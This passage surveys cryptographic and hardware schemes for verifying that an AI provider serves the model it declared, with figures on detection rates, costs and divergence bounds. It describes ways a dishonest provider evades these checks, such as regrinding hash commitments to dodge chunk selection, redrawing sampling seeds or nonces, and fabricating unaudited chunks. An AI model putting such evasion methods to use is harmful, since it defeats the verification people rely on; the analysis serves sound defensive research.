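Systems like FlashProve prove an integer version of the model, because exact proofs of floating-point arithmetic take a lot of computation. If the provider serves the floating-point version, it cannot prove an answer on which the two versions disagree. Lim and Yong measured this gap for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The two versions chose the same top token at about 85 per cent of positions in a set of Wikipedia texts. The average KL(floating-point||integer) was 0.118 nats per position, which would come to 59 nats over 500 tokens. If the provider deploys the integer version, a safety argument needs the opposite direction, KL(integer||floating-point).

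An accepted full proof strongly bounds how far the outputs can diverge from the integer model's distribution. If the provider had only one possible seed, the divergence is zero, apart from the tiny chance that a false proof passes. If the provider could choose among n seeds, the divergence is at most ln n. Any divergence between the integer model and the base must be added to this bound.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

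Lim and Yong reduce the cost by proving only part of each run. Their protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, dates from September 2026 and works as follows:

1. The provider divides the run into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next.
2. A random draw selects a few chunks. The protocol always adds the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.
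3. The provider proves the arithmetic of those chunks, and the verifier checks the proofs without the weights.

For Llama-2-70B, the run had 163 chunks. The provider proved the first, the last and three of the other 161, so the audit would catch a single invalid chunk among those 161 with probability 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. If eight of the 161 were invalid and the provider proved 20 at random, the probability of catching at least one would be about 66 per cent. The run was a small test with a maximum context of eight tokens. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol.

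The random draw has the same weakness as a provider-chosen seed. In the simplest version, a hash of the provider's commitments determines which chunks it must prove. A provider can fabricate part of the run, see which chunks the hash selects, and change its commitments until the hash no longer selects the fabricated part. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2 with two invalid chunks among 25 candidates. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. With ten random chunks per audit, the attack needed three attempts on average and 16 at worst. For the 70B run, avoiding selection of one invalid chunk would take 1.02 attempts on average.

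Their remedy is external randomness. A service records exactly one set of commitments for each request, and a beacon value published afterwards selects the chunks, so the provider gets only one draw per request.

One accepted proof gives no upper bound on divergence, because a fabricated chunk usually goes undetected and can lead to an answer the model would never give. Many audits together can limit how often this happens. If a provider fabricates one chunk in a fixed share s of its answers, and independent audits of 10,000 answers find no fabrication, then s is at most 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This s is the probability in the earlier two-number report, and the divergence of the remaining answers needs separate evidence. The protocol also proves only greedy decoding, which leaves the provider no random seed to redraw but differs from a base that samples.

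### Proving native inference

FlashProve-Next, a single-author preprint by Song from November 2026, avoids the integer model. The provider commits to its deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling key, then serves requests in ordinary floating point and records the intermediate values. Afterwards, it proves that randomly selected pieces of the computation match the committed model within the hardware's rounding error, and that randomly selected tokens follow the sampling rule. In Song's tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed pieces fell outside the tolerance.

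At the default settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. All 105 randomly selected tokens have to follow the rule, so a provider that replaced 249 of 500 tokens would have almost no chance of passing. The checks are therefore stricter than Song suggests in saying that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. With five bad tokens, however, a provider would pass 35 per cent of the time, and it can change a salt and try again. Five freely chosen tokens are enough to reverse the meaning of an answer. Lowering the threshold from half to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

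Song uses enough samples to withstand 2^64 retries. With 105 samples and half the tokens bad, a single attempt passes with probability 2^(−105), so the probability that at least one of 2^64 attempts passes is at most 2^(−41). An external seed limits the retries. If the check allows for 2^30 attempts and accepts an error probability of one in a million instead of one in a trillion, the total falls from 315 samples to 153.

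The seed for the sampling noise comes from the committed key, a client nonce and a server nonce. The client nonce stops the provider from reusing an old answer and its proof. The server nonce stops clients from learning about the model's logits by repeating a request with the same nonce. But the provider draws the server nonce itself and can redraw it until it gets an answer it likes. Song notes that the system does not protect against this. The provider could instead commit to its nonce before the client sends its own, but this would add an exchange of messages.

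Even if every token were checked, a provider would have some room to influence which tokens are chosen. To save work, the sampler first picks a group of 32 tokens with Gumbel noise, then uses a single random number to pick a token within the group. Song estimates that, at temperature 1, a provider could raise a token's probability by up to about 0.25 per cent of its group's probability. A one-in-a-million token in a group with probability 1/2 could become about 1,250 times as likely. With one token per group, the increase would be at most about 0.75 per cent of each token's own probability, or 3.7 nats over 500 tokens.

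Rounding errors in earlier layers could add to this. Lim and Yong cite work by Or Zamir, who built networks in which small errors, each within the tolerance for its layer, steer the final result. Acceptance by FlashProve-Next therefore gives no upper bound on divergence at any of its published settings.

### Spot checks by a verifier with the weights

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes much less computation and suits a verifier who has the weights but no GPU. The provider commits to the activations of every layer. The verifier then picks some layers, asks for a few committed numbers from each, and recomputes them from the weights and the layer's committed inputs. In tests with several kinds of tampering, the method detected 96 per cent of attacks, compared with 83 per cent for TOPLOC.

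With a fixed rule for choosing layers, a provider would know which ones are safe to alter, so Baser and colleagues add random choices after the provider has committed. If an audit covers a given layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's numbers is wrong, and the verifier checks k of them, the provider passes with probability at most 1 − p(1 − (1 − ρ)^k), apart from a negligible term. With p = 0.25, ρ = 0.01 and k = 100, this bound is 84 per cent. As with Sampled Layerwise Proofs, one acceptance gives no upper bound on divergence. The check also does not cover the seed, so a provider that redraws seeds and computes each answer honestly always passes.

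| System | Test | Provider's extra time | Verifier's time | Verifier needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, whole run | 803 s | 3.95 s | No |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s, plus 13.5 hours for the integer run | 46 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 s | 10.8 s | No |
| TensorCommitments | Llama 2 13B, sampled layers | 0.10 s | 0.012 s | Yes |

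For FlashProve-Next, ordinary inference took 5.5 seconds and proving took about 103 times as long. Song suggests proving only about 1 per cent of answers, with the provider committing to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove.

### Random re-execution and penalties

Some networks pay strangers to run models and have other participants repeat part of the work. In VeriLLM, a verifiable random function assigns each job to one machine and several verifiers, all of which hold the same weights. Each verifier reads the finished text in one pass, which Wang and colleagues estimate takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to generate it. The verifiers commit to their own results before learning which numbers they will have to reveal, so they cannot skip the work and copy the answer. Participants who report wrong numbers lose money they deposited in advance.

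VeriLLM assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority. If 30 per cent of the verifiers in a large network are dishonest, this happens in about 16 per cent of committees of five. A machine whose work the committee rejects can ask for a larger committee. If a committee accepts incorrect work, Wang and colleagues rely on an honest verifier to submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error.

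Verifiers compare internal activations, but their only check on the text itself is whether the last token is the model's most likely one. Earlier tokens written by hand would pass, as they would with activation fingerprints, so acceptance gives no upper bound on divergence.

Proof-of-sampling protocols also have participants repeat randomly chosen jobs, and penalise providers whose results do not match. Lim and Yong give a condition for such penalties to deter a provider that cares only about its expected profit:

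a × p × F > g,

where a is the probability of an audit, p the probability that an audit detects the cheating, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. If audits cover 10 per cent of answers and always detect cheating, the penalty has to exceed 10 times the gain. At the 3/161 detection rate of the 70B run, it has to exceed 54 times the gain if every answer gets an audit, and 537 times if 10 per cent do.

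These penalties work best against providers who cheat to save computing costs, since they save only a little on each answer. If a provider would gain a million dollars from one manipulated answer, the penalty would have to exceed ten million dollars to deter it, even with perfect detection and 10 per cent audits. No penalty deters seed redrawing if the provider chooses the seed, because re-execution reproduces the answer exactly and the probability of detection, p, is zero. The deterrence condition concerns incentives and gives no upper bound on divergence.

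### Trusted hardware and interactive proofs

Trusted hardware signs a statement of the code and weights it runs, so the verifier needs neither the weights nor a proof of the arithmetic. But the verifier has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and Song notes that the protection ties a provider to particular GPUs. The throughput overhead is under 3 per cent on a busy server and 15.4 per cent for a single request.

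If the chip is secure and the signed program derives its seed from a client nonce and a key that never leaves the chip, the outputs have zero divergence from the declared sampler. If the program draws its own seed, the operator can run the same request 1,000 times and release the answer it prefers. Encrypting each answer so that only the client can read it would stop the operator from choosing by content, but the operator could still choose by length or timing.

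Interactive proofs about distributions do not require trusting the hardware, but they allow much weaker conclusions. The verifier draws samples from the provider's system and asks an untrusted prover questions about their distribution, such as how likely each sample was. The answers can reduce the number of samples needed for some tests, but by an extension of the earlier mixture argument, they cannot give an upper bound on KL divergence.

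A dishonest provider can mix a rare behaviour into its system, as in that argument, and answer every question as if the behaviour were absent. If no sample contains the behaviour, the verifier sees exactly what an honest provider would have shown. A verifier who draws N samples will often miss a behaviour mixed in with weight 1/N. Such a mixture changes the total variation distance by at most 1/N, so an interactive proof can still bound that distance.
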